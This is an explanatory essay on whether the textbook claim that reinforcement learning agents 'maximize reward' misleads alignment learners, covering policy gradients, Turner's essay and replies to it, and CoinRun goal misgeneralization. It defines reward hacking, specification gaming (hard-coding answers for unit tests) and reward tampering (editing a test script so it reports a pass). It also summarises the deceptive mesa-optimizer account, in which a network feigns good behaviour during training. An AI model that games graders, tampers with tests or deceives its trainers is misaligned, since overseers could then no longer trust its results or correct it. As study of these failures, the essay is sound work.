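# Does "agents maximize reward" mislead people learning AI alignment?

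## What the textbook sentence says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour in response. The usual definition comes from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's best-known textbook. In the opening chapter, they describe the subject as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". A few pages later, they write that the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward" over the long run, rather than at each step.

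The textbook sentence, shortened to "agents maximize reward", is among the first things students of reinforcement learning hear. Many people carry it into AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Some alignment researchers think it leads people to believe, falsely, that a system trained on reward will end up wanting reward. Others answer that the sentence correctly describes training, or that capable systems may well come to pursue reward regardless of what the textbooks meant. Part of the disagreement is substantive, and part arises because the sentence has at least three meanings.

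Current teaching materials use nearly the same wording. A slide in Welleck's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for Carnegie Mellon's course on language processing, reads "Agent tries to maximize reward". *Part 1*, the first page of the concepts section in OpenAI's Spinning Up course, states, "The goal of the agent is to maximize its cumulative reward". Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* applies the statement to "any RL agent" and bases it on the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximizing some expected sum of rewards. In his primer on language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes that the algorithms are "designed to maximize the future, discounted reward", then in the next sentence calls the sum of those rewards "the objective of the agent", shifting from the algorithms to the agent without comment.

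### A rover with seven stops

In an example from *Lecture 1* of Stanford's reinforcement learning course (Brunskill, 2026), a Mars rover moves along a row of seven locations. The rover's location is the state, the information its next decision depends on. At each step the rover can take one of two actions, TryLeft or TryRight. The leftmost location gives a reward of +1, the rightmost gives +10, and the five between them give nothing.

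A policy is the rule that determines what the rover does based on what it observes. Brunskill's sample policy is to choose TryRight in all seven locations. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay.

Suppose every move succeeds, the rover starts in the middle, and the episode stops when it reaches either end. Driving right then brings rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10. The return is 10 without discounting and 7.29 with γ = 0.9. Discounting can change which direction gives the higher return. With γ = 0.5, a rover in the second location gets a return of 0.5 by driving one step left to the small reward and about 0.31 by driving five steps right to the large one.

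Now give the policy a dial. Let θ be the probability that the rover picks TryRight, the same probability at every location, and let training adjust θ and nothing else. (A language model has billions of such parameters, and θ then stands for all of them together.) The training objective, J(θ), is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ: the average over every episode that the policy could produce, with likelier episodes weighing more. For the rover, starting in the middle and without discounting, the objective works out to

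J(θ) = 1 + 9θ³ / (θ³ + (1 − θ)³)

where the fraction is the chance of reaching the right-hand end first. A rover that picks its direction by coin toss has θ = 0.5 and J = 5.5. At θ = 0.6 the objective is already about 7.9, and at θ = 0.9 it is 9.99.

Nobody can write such a formula down for anything larger than a toy problem, so the training algorithm works from samples. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages the returns to estimate J. It uses the same episodes to estimate which small change to the parameters would raise J, makes that change, then discards the episodes and runs new ones. Policy gradient methods, the family that developers mostly use on language models, do this by making sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. For the rover, this process gradually raises θ from 0.5 towards 1.

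### Three readings

"The agent maximizes reward" can be any of these claims about the rover:

1. The search reading: the training algorithm looks for parameters with a high J(θ).
2. The score reading: the policy that comes out of training does in fact collect a high return.
3. The aim reading: the trained policy aims at reward. It picks its actions because they lead to reward, and it would pick others if the reward lay elsewhere.

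Once training stops at θ = 0.99, the rover collects 10 almost every time, so the score reading is now true, as the search reading was throughout. The aim reading can be tested by swapping the two prizes without training the rover further. Whatever the rover is told, it drives right exactly as before and now collects 1. This is because its entire policy is a single number, the probability of steering right, and nothing in it represents reward.

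This point doesn't depend on the rover being unnaturally simple. Sutton and Barto write in *Introduction* that a policy "may be a simple function or lookup table", and a lookup table that training has filled in well will score well even though it has no aims.

The score reading can also be false when the search reading is true. A rover that starts at θ = 0.1 reaches the right-hand end only about once in 730 episodes, so a training run of a few hundred episodes may never reach the large prize. If it doesn't, every episode ends on the left with a reward of +1, and a simple policy gradient method makes TryLeft even more likely. The algorithm is working as designed, but the rover gets a return of 1 out of a possible 10. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the rover has explored too little. A system could also, in principle, aim at reward and be bad at getting it, so each reading needs its own evidence.

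The sentence sounds right to people who know the subject well largely because of the word "agent". Sutton and Barto use it in the textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, to mean "the learner and decision maker", so an agent in their sense includes the training algorithm. If the algorithm keeps running after the prizes have changed places, and the policy still tries the left now and then, the rover will eventually turn around, so the learner and policy together do follow the reward.

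But when Welleck applies the scheme to text generation, the agent is "the language model", meaning the network alone. This turns a claim about the network and its training algorithm together into a claim about just the network. The network is what people download, deploy and worry about, and it usually comes without the training algorithm.

Once "agent" means the network, it is easy to slip into the aim reading. OpenAI tells students that since the policy is essentially the agent's brain, people commonly say "The policy is trying to maximize reward." *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a paper on training language models for long tasks, describes J(θ) as the reward "the agent anticipates receiving", which presents a statistical expectation as something the agent itself expects. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent that "adjusts its behaviour" to receive greater rewards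 in future, although the training algorithm does the adjusting. The equations behind these phrases are still the usual ones, and a careful reader can recover the search reading from them.

Writers can also describe the same thing without an agent who wants anything. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models as judges, describes the reward as "a scalar weighting factor on the policy gradient", a number that makes some updates larger and others smaller. Lambert, in his chapter on preferences, calls rewards "a signal to tune behavior" and traces the word to the study of animal behaviour. That origin may partly explain why people think of reward as something an agent wants, since they are familiar with rewards for animals such as rats.

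The rover example shows that the aim reading does not follow from the other two, but that reading could still be true of some systems. Most methods in Sutton and Barto's book estimate values, which are predictions of future reward, and choose actions by comparing the estimates. Some also plan using a model of the environment that includes predicted rewards. If such a planner receives an updated map with the large prize on the left, it will turn left without further training, which looks a good deal like aiming at reward. Whether a large network trained by policy gradient comes to contain something similar is an empirical question that the definition of J cannot settle.

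### Where the reward comes from in a language model

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. They usually then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses before starting reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, the policy as the model itself, and an episode as one complete response. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when a grader gives it a single score. The grader may be a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses; a rule that checks whether the final answer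 matches the known one or the code passes its unit tests; or another language model instructed to judge the response. In Welleck's example, the prompt is "What is 2+3?", and a response earns a reward of 1 if it concludes with 5 and 0 if it concludes with 23.

Two facts about this arrangement matter for the three readings, and they support opposite conclusions. First, the score is not part of the state. It goes to the training algorithm after the response is complete, and in the standard set-up it is never an input to the network, so there is no obvious way for the model to know its reward as such, let alone care about it. Second, unlike the one-parameter rover, a pretrained network has absorbed a great deal of text about exams, test suites, human raters and reinforcement learning before its first reward. It could therefore represent a grader and work out what the grader would like, though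 it doesn't necessarily do so.

### Four terms for a score that goes wrong

Graders are imperfect, so behaviour that nobody wanted can produce a high J(θ). Researchers have several terms for this and use them loosely, so it helps to define them here.

Reward hacking is the usual term for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, though people dispute whether it should cover so much. The classic example, which Yang and colleagues retell, is a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the boat for collecting items as well as for winning the race, and training produced a boat that circled one small area, kept collecting the same items, and never finished.

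The reward function need not be written by hand. In *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) describes an experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to get to a key, but the policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's explanation is that people tend to prefer clips that show progress towards something good, so the fitted function rewarded being on the way to the key as if that were valuable in itself.

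He also shows with a three-state example how small such an error can be. Passing through the middle state gives a reward of −1, and the goal beyond it gives a large reward M, but after each visit to the goal the system spends a very long time back at the start. If the reward function mistakenly assigns the middle state just M/20, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever. That policy's true average reward is −1, the worst available.

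Specification gaming means finding an unintended solution that the grader accepts. For example, a model asked for a function that sorts lists, and graded with five unit tests, may write a function that recognises those five lists and returns the stored answers. The code passes the tests without altering them. Yang and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a model rewarded for rigorous-looking reasoning learns to add logical connectives without doing the reasoning.

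Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or stores the reward. In the same sorting task, it would be tampering if the model left its broken function alone and edited the test script to report a pass whatever the code does. Unlike hard-coding the five answers, which exploits a weak test, this edit removes the test altogether.

Wireheading is pursuing reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task the signal was meant to track. The name comes from the image of a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. A wireheading rover would find the memory cell that holds its score, write in the largest number that fits, and stop driving.

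The aim reading is part of the definition of wireheading, but it isn't needed to explain the boat. Training searched for high-scoring behaviour and circling scored highly, so the boat's policy could have learned to circle without representing points or wanting them. Tampering is harder to classify, because two different causes can produce the same edited file. A model might edit the test script because similar edits scored well during training and became a habit, or because it has worked out where the score comes from and is trying to raise it.

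## The case that the sentence misleads

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known objection to the textbook sentence. Turner says he still believed that trained agents try to get reward after writing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He now thinks this is usually false, and that textbooks assert it with little evidence.

Turner disputes the aim reading. He denies that trained policies will generally become what he calls reward optimizers, systems that reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Because this definition concerns choices, a system could meet it without explicitly representing reward. Turner doesn't deny that trained policies collect a lot of reward.

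Turner's main example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were about friends, a nearby shop, and getting out a wallet at the till, so the reward strengthens them. If the person had also thought about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would strengthen that thought too, and after enough meals the person might come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but expects it to produce a secondary motive at most, because a system learning a task is mostly processing the task.

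In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE (the simplest of them) and PPO (a popular refinement). Model-free systems don't plan with a model of their environment, so the note excludes planners like the rover that turns around when given a new map. It also excludes AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks its actions by predicted reward and that Turner agrees would maximize reward.

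### Where the reward enters

The pizza story is about brains, and it may fit the actual policy gradient update poorly, because a policy gradient method has no process that inspects thoughts.

Take a single decision in a situation s. The objective is each action's probability times its reward, added up over the available actions:

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a|s) · r(a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and it is the only part that depends on the parameters θ. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Then

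∇J = Σₐ r(a) · ∇π(a|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · r(a) · ∇log π(a|s)

because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The right-hand side is an average over actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. The algorithm can therefore estimate it by letting the policy act once and using whatever action it took:

Δθ = α · r · ∇log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely in that situation. The step size α and the reward r determine how far to move. A reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative one reverses the direction. In a longer episode, the algorithm sums these terms over all the steps, using the return in place of r.

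The policy π(a|s) takes only the state s as input and chooses an action before the reward r exists. The algorithm then uses r to scale one update and doesn't use it again. The strongest form of Turner's argument is that reward does nothing else in these methods. It shapes the policy's computations, but nothing in the formula puts reward into them as a goal.

A cleaning robot holding an empty can has two possible actions, binning it or waiting. Each action has a score, called a logit, and the policy turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With both logits at 0, each action has probability 0.5. For softmax, the factor ∇log π(a|s) is 1 − π(a) for the logit of the action taken and −π(b) for the logit of any other action b. *Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind and several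 universities, writes out this rule as an algorithm.

Suppose α = 1 and the robot bins the can for a reward of 1. The logit for binning rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5), to +0.5, and the logit for waiting falls to −0.5. The probability of binning rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second reward raises it to 0.82. If the first reward had been −1, the probability would have dropped to 0.27.

Those two logits are the whole policy. A reward of 10 with α = 0.1 would have produced the same logits, so nobody could determine the reward by inspecting the trained robot.

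### An action that the policy never tries

Suppose the robot also has a third option, taking the can to a recycling depot, which would earn 10 but which it initially chooses with probability 0.001. Binning and waiting are equally likely otherwise, and waiting earns nothing, so J is about 0.51.

Following the exact gradient of J would slightly raise the depot's logit. The gradient for any action's logit is π(a) · (r(a) − J), which for the depot is 0.001 × 9.49, or about +0.0095. But the algorithm can't compute this, because it has data only on the actions the policy takes. If the depot's probability stayed at 0.001, a run of 1,000 episodes would have a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of never visiting the depot.

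Each reward for binning lowers the probability of the depot, because the probabilities must sum to 1. One such reward lowers it from 0.001 to about 0.0009, and a hundred lower it to roughly 0.00014. With this decline, the chance that the agent misses the depot in all 1,000 episodes is over 90%.

The search reading is true throughout, since the algorithm climbs J as well as its samples allow. Yet the likely result is a robot that bins cans while a reward ten times as large goes uncollected. Developers use various methods to slow the decline in exploration, but no update can credit an action for a reward the policy never received. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Turner's essay, allowed one exception. A network uses the same parameters for many actions, so rewarding one action can also reinforce similar ones.

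### One habit under three descriptions

That spillover raises the question of what a reward strengthens. Suppose the robot has a slightly richer policy, in which an action's logit is the sum of up to three weights. The first weight counts if the action puts trash away, the second if it reaches the red object, and the third if it gets reward. During training, the bin is red and putting trash in it always gets reward, so that action meets all three conditions, while waiting meets none. All three weights start at zero.

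The robot bins a can and earns a reward of 1, so the formula raises each of the three weights by 0.5. Every later reward also raises all three equally, as long as the descriptions coincide. Turner makes the general point that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with it. (He applies the same reasoning to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.) When someone replaces the bin with a blue one and hangs a red fire extinguisher beside it, the weights support different actions, and nothing in the training record determines which one the robot should follow.

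A real network would not start out computing every feature equally strongly. How fast a weight grows depends on how strongly the network already computes the matching feature. If the network doesn't compute "gets reward" at all, the weight on that feature multiplies zero and never changes. Turner's argument depends on this. A robot's network needs features for trash and bins in order to act, but he asks why early training would strengthen thoughts about reward any more than thoughts about the blue walls of the room.

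The toy example also shows a flaw in the pizza story. All the weights started at zero, so none of them influenced the robot's first choice, yet they all grew. The update strengthens whatever would have made the action more likely, whether or not it led to the action. Turner accepted a similar correction in November 2022. He withdrew the claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, saying this isn't true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

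This matters because it means thoughts about reward need not come first. Matthew Gray, another commenter, asked whether the gradient would simply turn up a parameter that sets how hard the policy tries for reward. Quintin Pope had argued, against a similar proposal, that policy gradients can't move towards behaviour the system has never tried. Turner replied to Gray that such a parameter has to exist first, and that simpler habits may already be producing the rewarded action, which leaves little gradient for anything else. In the toy example, Gray's argument holds whenever the feature exists but fails, as Turner said, when it doesn't.

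Turner's assumption looks safe for a small network that learns one task from scratch. But a pretrained language model has been trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner wrote in the 2022 essay that he had not analysed that case. In 2025 he conceded that he had missed how pretraining would allow thoughts about reward early on, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

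### CoinRun

By then, Langosco, Koch and colleagues had produced the situation with the blue bin in a trained network, which they described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained a policy with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always placing the coin at the right-hand end, against a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot.

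The policy still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Training had reinforced "get the coin" and "go right" equally, and the network had learned to go right.

The trained policy may not have ignored the coin completely. The researchers calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the trained policy missed it less often. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), also found a small excess of 3.63% over its baseline, but suggested that skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain it.

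PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic estimates future reward and is the nearest thing in the system to a representation of reward. Averaged over 950 images, its estimate was high at the end of a level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just left of the wall, where the coin used to be. But in all 114 cases where the character got that far, the policy moved it on through the wall, away from the position with the highest estimated reward.

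The failure is easy to reduce. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the policy went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the policy to find them anywhere. The coin was always the right thing to reward, and the researchers changed only the training levels, so that going right no longer always led to the coin.

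These experiments can't show whether the repaired policy aims at reward, because the coin and the reward still coincide in every level. Separating them would take levels where the coin gives no reward and something else does, so that the policy has to choose between the two, as in Turner's definition. Results from a small network trained only on a platform game can show that reward need not become a policy's goal, but they give little idea of what a system that has learned about graders will do.

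### What convergence theorems guarantee

Someone with mathematical training may have another reason to believe the aim reading. Certain algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, one with the highest possible return, so they may infer that enough training eventually produces a reward maximizer.

Turner discusses value iteration, a method that keeps a table of value estimates for every state and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours. This guarantees that a large reward anywhere eventually raises the estimates for all the states that can lead to it. If people learned with such a guarantee, he argues, the existence of a very rewarding drug on the far side of the world would eventually send everyone travelling to take it. That doesn't happen, because the guarantee requires covering every state and action, and a real system that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

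That is mostly right, but there is an exception for policy gradients. *Small steps no more* proves that the softmax update above, with no added exploration and any constant learning rate, converges to the best action with probability 1. As an action's probability nears 1, the factor 1 − π(a) shrinks, so the probability rises too slowly for the policy to stop sampling the alternatives. The robot would therefore eventually reach the depot.

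Training may take a very long time to reach the best reward. The proof covers one-step problems with a fixed list of actions and no ties in average reward, and it concerns the limit of infinite training. In the paper's simulations with four actions, one in ten runs at a learning rate of 100 and three in ten at 1,000 were still far from the best reward after a million steps.

Training can also be slow to find the best actions when gradients are exact and there is no sampling error. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes an example where the best action starts at probability 0.01 and a worse one at 0.05. The updates first move towards the worse action, and the best one becomes less likely. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for problems with many steps, the number of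 updates needed can equal the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter.

If training did converge, the theorem would establish the score reading, which a lookup table can satisfy. But if the training environment contains some way to get reward without doing the task, an optimal policy uses it, and that policy is a reward optimizer by Turner's own definition, whatever is going on inside it. So a great deal depends on whether training ever reaches such an action. Turner expects that real systems won't explore their way into wireheading, because indiscriminate exploration is ruinous. That reason fits a robot in traffic better than a language model in a sandbox, where a failed attempt does almost no harm.

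### Reinforcement schedule or utility function

Turner separately proposes reading a reward function as a reinforcement schedule, a plan for what to strengthen, when, and by how much. On this reading, reward isn't an optimization target. He thinks most practitioners instead read a reward function as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, so they take a reward of 1 for binned trash to express how good it is to have the trash binned.

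He cites reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the utility reading. Shaping means adding rewards for progress, so that a system can learn even if it rarely reaches the real goal. A well-known 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell does this without changing how policies rank. The rover from the opening section shows how.

We can give each of the rover's seven stops a potential, which is 0 at the two ends and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the stops between them, from left to right. The reward for each move then changes by the potential of the new stop minus that of the old one. Driving right from the middle now earns +1, +1 and 10 − 5 = 5, a return of 7. Driving left earns −1, −1 and 1 − 1 = 0, a return of −2. Whatever route the rover takes, the changes over an episode add up to −3, so every policy's return falls by 3 and the ranking of policies stays the same.

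Training can go very differently, however. The rover that starts with a strong habit of driving left used to earn +1 in nearly every episode, and each +1 strengthened the habit. Now it earns −2, and each −2 weakens it. The difference arises because training samples only a handful of episodes. Averaged over every possible episode, the two reward functions give the same gradient. So two functions that are interchangeable as utilities push this rover in opposite directions when used as reinforcement. Turner therefore has a good case about what individual rewards mean.

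The reward schedule still has to give the intended behavior a higher total than the alternatives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal. The cyclist circled the goal forever. The paper also quotes Sutton and Barto's advice not to use the reward signal to convey knowledge about how to achieve the task, which is nearly the opposite of Turner's view.

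Their own results test that view. They write r for the reward function that expresses what people want in itself, and V\* for the value function, which measures how much reward a state can be expected to lead to. A means to an end has low r and high V\*. The reward function used in training, r̂, mixes the two up to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling,

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*

with β above 0 and at most 1. They formulate the three-state example described in the opening section to show how little mixing it takes to do harm. For any fixed β, however small, if the prize M is large enough and the wait after it long enough, every policy that maximizes r̂ stays in the middle state forever, the worst outcome available.

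The standard way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mixture without anyone intending it. Suppose people compare two short clips partly by where each seems to be heading, while the fitting procedure assumes they judge only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited, then the fitted function is V\* plus a constant, so β = 1. With a one-in-ten chance of leaving the start at each step, any M above about 1.12 then leads to the worst outcome, so the prize needn't be large.

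Under thorough training, a reward function behaves much like a utility function, and a developer who gives rewards only to speed up learning may get a policy that stops halfway through the task. This counts against the claim that reward is not an optimization target at all. A single reward doesn't have to measure how good anything is, but the return ranks policies, and the algorithm uses that ranking to guide its search. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on systems that learn their own goals, told Turner that he too understood reward as a criterion for reinforcement. He said that whether to call such a criterion an "objective" was a matter of terminology, and he seems to be right on this narrower point.

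The theorems don't address the claim about what policies aim at. They assume that training finds the maximum of r̂, which Turner doubts. And a policy that stays in the middle state need not represent r̂, just as the rover doesn't represent its prizes.

A policy can also come to treat means as ends even when the reward function does not mix the two. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy in mazes with keys and chests, where opening a chest uses up a key and only opening chests earns reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the policy went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

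## The case that the sentence is right about training

Defenders of the textbook sentence claim that "agents maximize reward" correctly describes the training algorithm. They can still accept that a trained policy can run past the coin.

Some of Turner's evidence fits the claim about training better than it fits his argument. To show that the field expects policies to want reward, he quotes a survey in which the agent's job is to find a policy that gets as much reinforcement as possible over the long run. The agent that finds a policy must be the learner, not the policy itself, and the learner does search for policies with a high expected return.

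### Two targets

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's target. He avoids "the agent's target" because it could mean either. In the rover example, the algorithm's target is J(θ), and the policy, being a single number, has no target.

Ngo disliked Turner's title because it implies that there is only one target. He pointed out that humans don't aim at genetic fitness, but that it would be unhelpful to tell biologists that evolution therefore doesn't optimize for it. He predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked the question in his terms. Turner's evidence to the contrary came from private conversations, including one with a senior researcher who wrongly predicted the result of a training scenario and admitted the mistake.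 Neither had a survey, so it is unclear how common the confusion is.

*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, between the target states that a learned policy pursues and the success metric that the reward function computes. But it then says that an agent typically comes to pursue target states "as a consequence of optimizing for a success metric", which again describes a single agent as both pursuing the target states and optimizing the metric.

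Another version of the defence is that researchers themselves aim for high reward. When they develop new training methods, they want policies that score highly, as well as methods that need little computing power and work across many tasks. This is plainly true, and it qualifies the example of the robot that never finds the recycling depot. The example may be right about one run of a simple algorithm, but researchers discard algorithms that leave large rewards uncollected, so the search for high return extends over years of work by many people. Still, those people select for a high score, and a policy can achieve one without aiming at it.

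### The argument with Hubinger and van Merwijk

Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk complained instead that they had already made Turner's point. In a 2019 paper with colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. For example, designers optimized the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap isn't optimizing for anything.

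"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The training algorithm fits this definition and is called the base optimizer. Its base objective in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. Training may also produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that runs its own search ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The mesa-objective is whatever that search looks for. Once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective.

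Their example works like the robot's red bin. Every door in a set of mazes happens to be red during training, and the system gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. If someone then paints the doors blue, a competent policy might go for either doors or red things. Turner's essay has almost the same example, in which the goal happens to be the only red object around.

Vladimir Mikulik, another author of the 2019 paper, had also pointed out that the policy chooses actions without access to the reward signal. In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), he concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. That seems too strong, because people work for a good reputation after their death, which they will never observe, and a policy that can predict what a grader will like could pursue a score it never sees.

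The claim that earlier work made this point first is right if the sentence is read as being about what agents aim for. Turner cites Mikulik's essay in a footnote, and after rereading it he wrote that he was pleasantly surprised by how well it handled the matter. He replied to van Merwijk that the 2019 paper still calls reward an "objective", which obscures the fact that reward generates updates to the network. He compared this use of the word to calling a blue cake red.

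Van Merwijk replied that the dispute was terminological. He gave two statements to compare. In both, a reward function affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations in the model, and it doesn't encode the model's goal. They differ only in whether the reward function is called an objective function, and he asked what difference that made.

He also argued that the paper's account of deception depends on the mechanism Turner accused it of hiding. In that account, a network with its own goal figures out how training works and temporarily behaves well so that training reinforces the network as it is. The account would make no sense if the algorithm's objective automatically became the network's.

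Van Merwijk is right about meaning, because his two statements lead to exactly the same predictions about any network. Turner's worry about communication still applies, and van Merwijk partly shared it. He had met people who read the 2019 paper and still expected wireheading from systems that never had the option during training. But he added that some people kept making the same mistakes after reading Turner's explanation, so new vocabulary may not fix the problem either.

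### What the new terms don't settle

Once the two targets are named separately, people still disagree most about whether policies tend to acquire reward as their own target. Clearer wording can't settle this, because it is a question about trained systems.

Turner and Ngo also disagree about how much work to put into reward functions. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize, because he doesn't expect training to produce a system that maximizes them. He thinks they should concentrate on the kind of thinking that training builds into the network. Ngo agreed with that aim but considered better reward functions one of the few good tools for achieving it. Turner replied that he had relatively little idea which changes to a reward function would improve the network's thinking.

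Ngo answered that rewarding systems for lying to us will tend to give us less honest systems. One can construct exceptions, but it's a reasonable working hypothesis. Turner accepted this common-sense version but kept his doubts about more ambitious schemes, such as amplification, in which AI systems help people grade.

Ngo has the stronger argument in this exchange, but CoinRun shows a limit to his tool, because researchers fixed the problem there by changing the training levels without changing the reward function.

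### Rewards as a way to state goals

Textbooks also use the language of reward maximization to specify problems. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed and Hugging Face's course relies on, makes more sense as a claim that any goal a designer has can be written as a reward function, though it can sound like a claim about what agents want.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when that is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions on the ranking come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth is new:

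1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on t.

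They prove that a ranking satisfies all five if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount function γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t·h is the step t followed by the history h, the empty history has value 0, and lotteries rank by their expected u. Applying the equation repeatedly turns u into a discounted sum of rewards. The first four conditions already allow a reward for each step, namely the change in u, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition lets it depend on the current step alone.

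Some ordinary goals fail the test. Suppose a taxi operator wants the highest fares, provided that average energy use stays within 10 units. A slow route brings in 5 and uses 8 units, while a fast route brings in 9 and uses 12. The fast route exceeds the limit, so the slow one is better. If each route is instead mixed half and half with a day in the garage, which earns and uses nothing, the slow mixture averages 2.5 in fares and the fast one 4.5. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the fast one is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can also violate continuity.

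*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable one-step reward function. One such task is to act differently in two states. For example, suppose a guard robot should patrol left in the morning and right in the evening, or the reverse. The returns of left-right and right-left add up to the same total as the returns of left-left and right-right, because each pair uses all four possible rewards once. If the two varied patrols tie for the highest return, the other two must tie with them. This task violates the fifth condition, and the remedy is to include the morning's direction in the state.

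None of this mathematics involves training. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the case where the goal belongs to the agent from the case, common in practice, where it belongs to a designer who sends the agent a signal. In the second case, the reward function expresses the designer's goal, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the resulting policy will have that goal too.

### Reward is enough

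*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes something bolder, that maximizing one simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. The paper warns readers not to confuse this with the reward hypothesis. In its example, a system gets a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well, the system might have to learn about tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company. The paper's main practical evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

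Turner first called this thesis obviously wrong. Ngo replied that reward can be enough to produce intelligent behaviour whether or not the policy aims at reward. Turner then reread the paper, decided he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment. He still thought Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points.

He was right to withdraw it. Silver and colleagues say that they don't examine the nature of the agent, and they define a good agent as one that does well at maximizing cumulative reward. A pebble collector that cared only about pebbles would satisfy their hypothesis. Their agent also receives each reward as an observation and acts on its whole history, so it is much more like a learner than a network with fixed parameters.

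Singh and Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough* with two others, also worked on *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which leaves it to future research whether reward can induce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a reply to *Reward is enough*, objects to relying on a single number.

### Criticism from within the field

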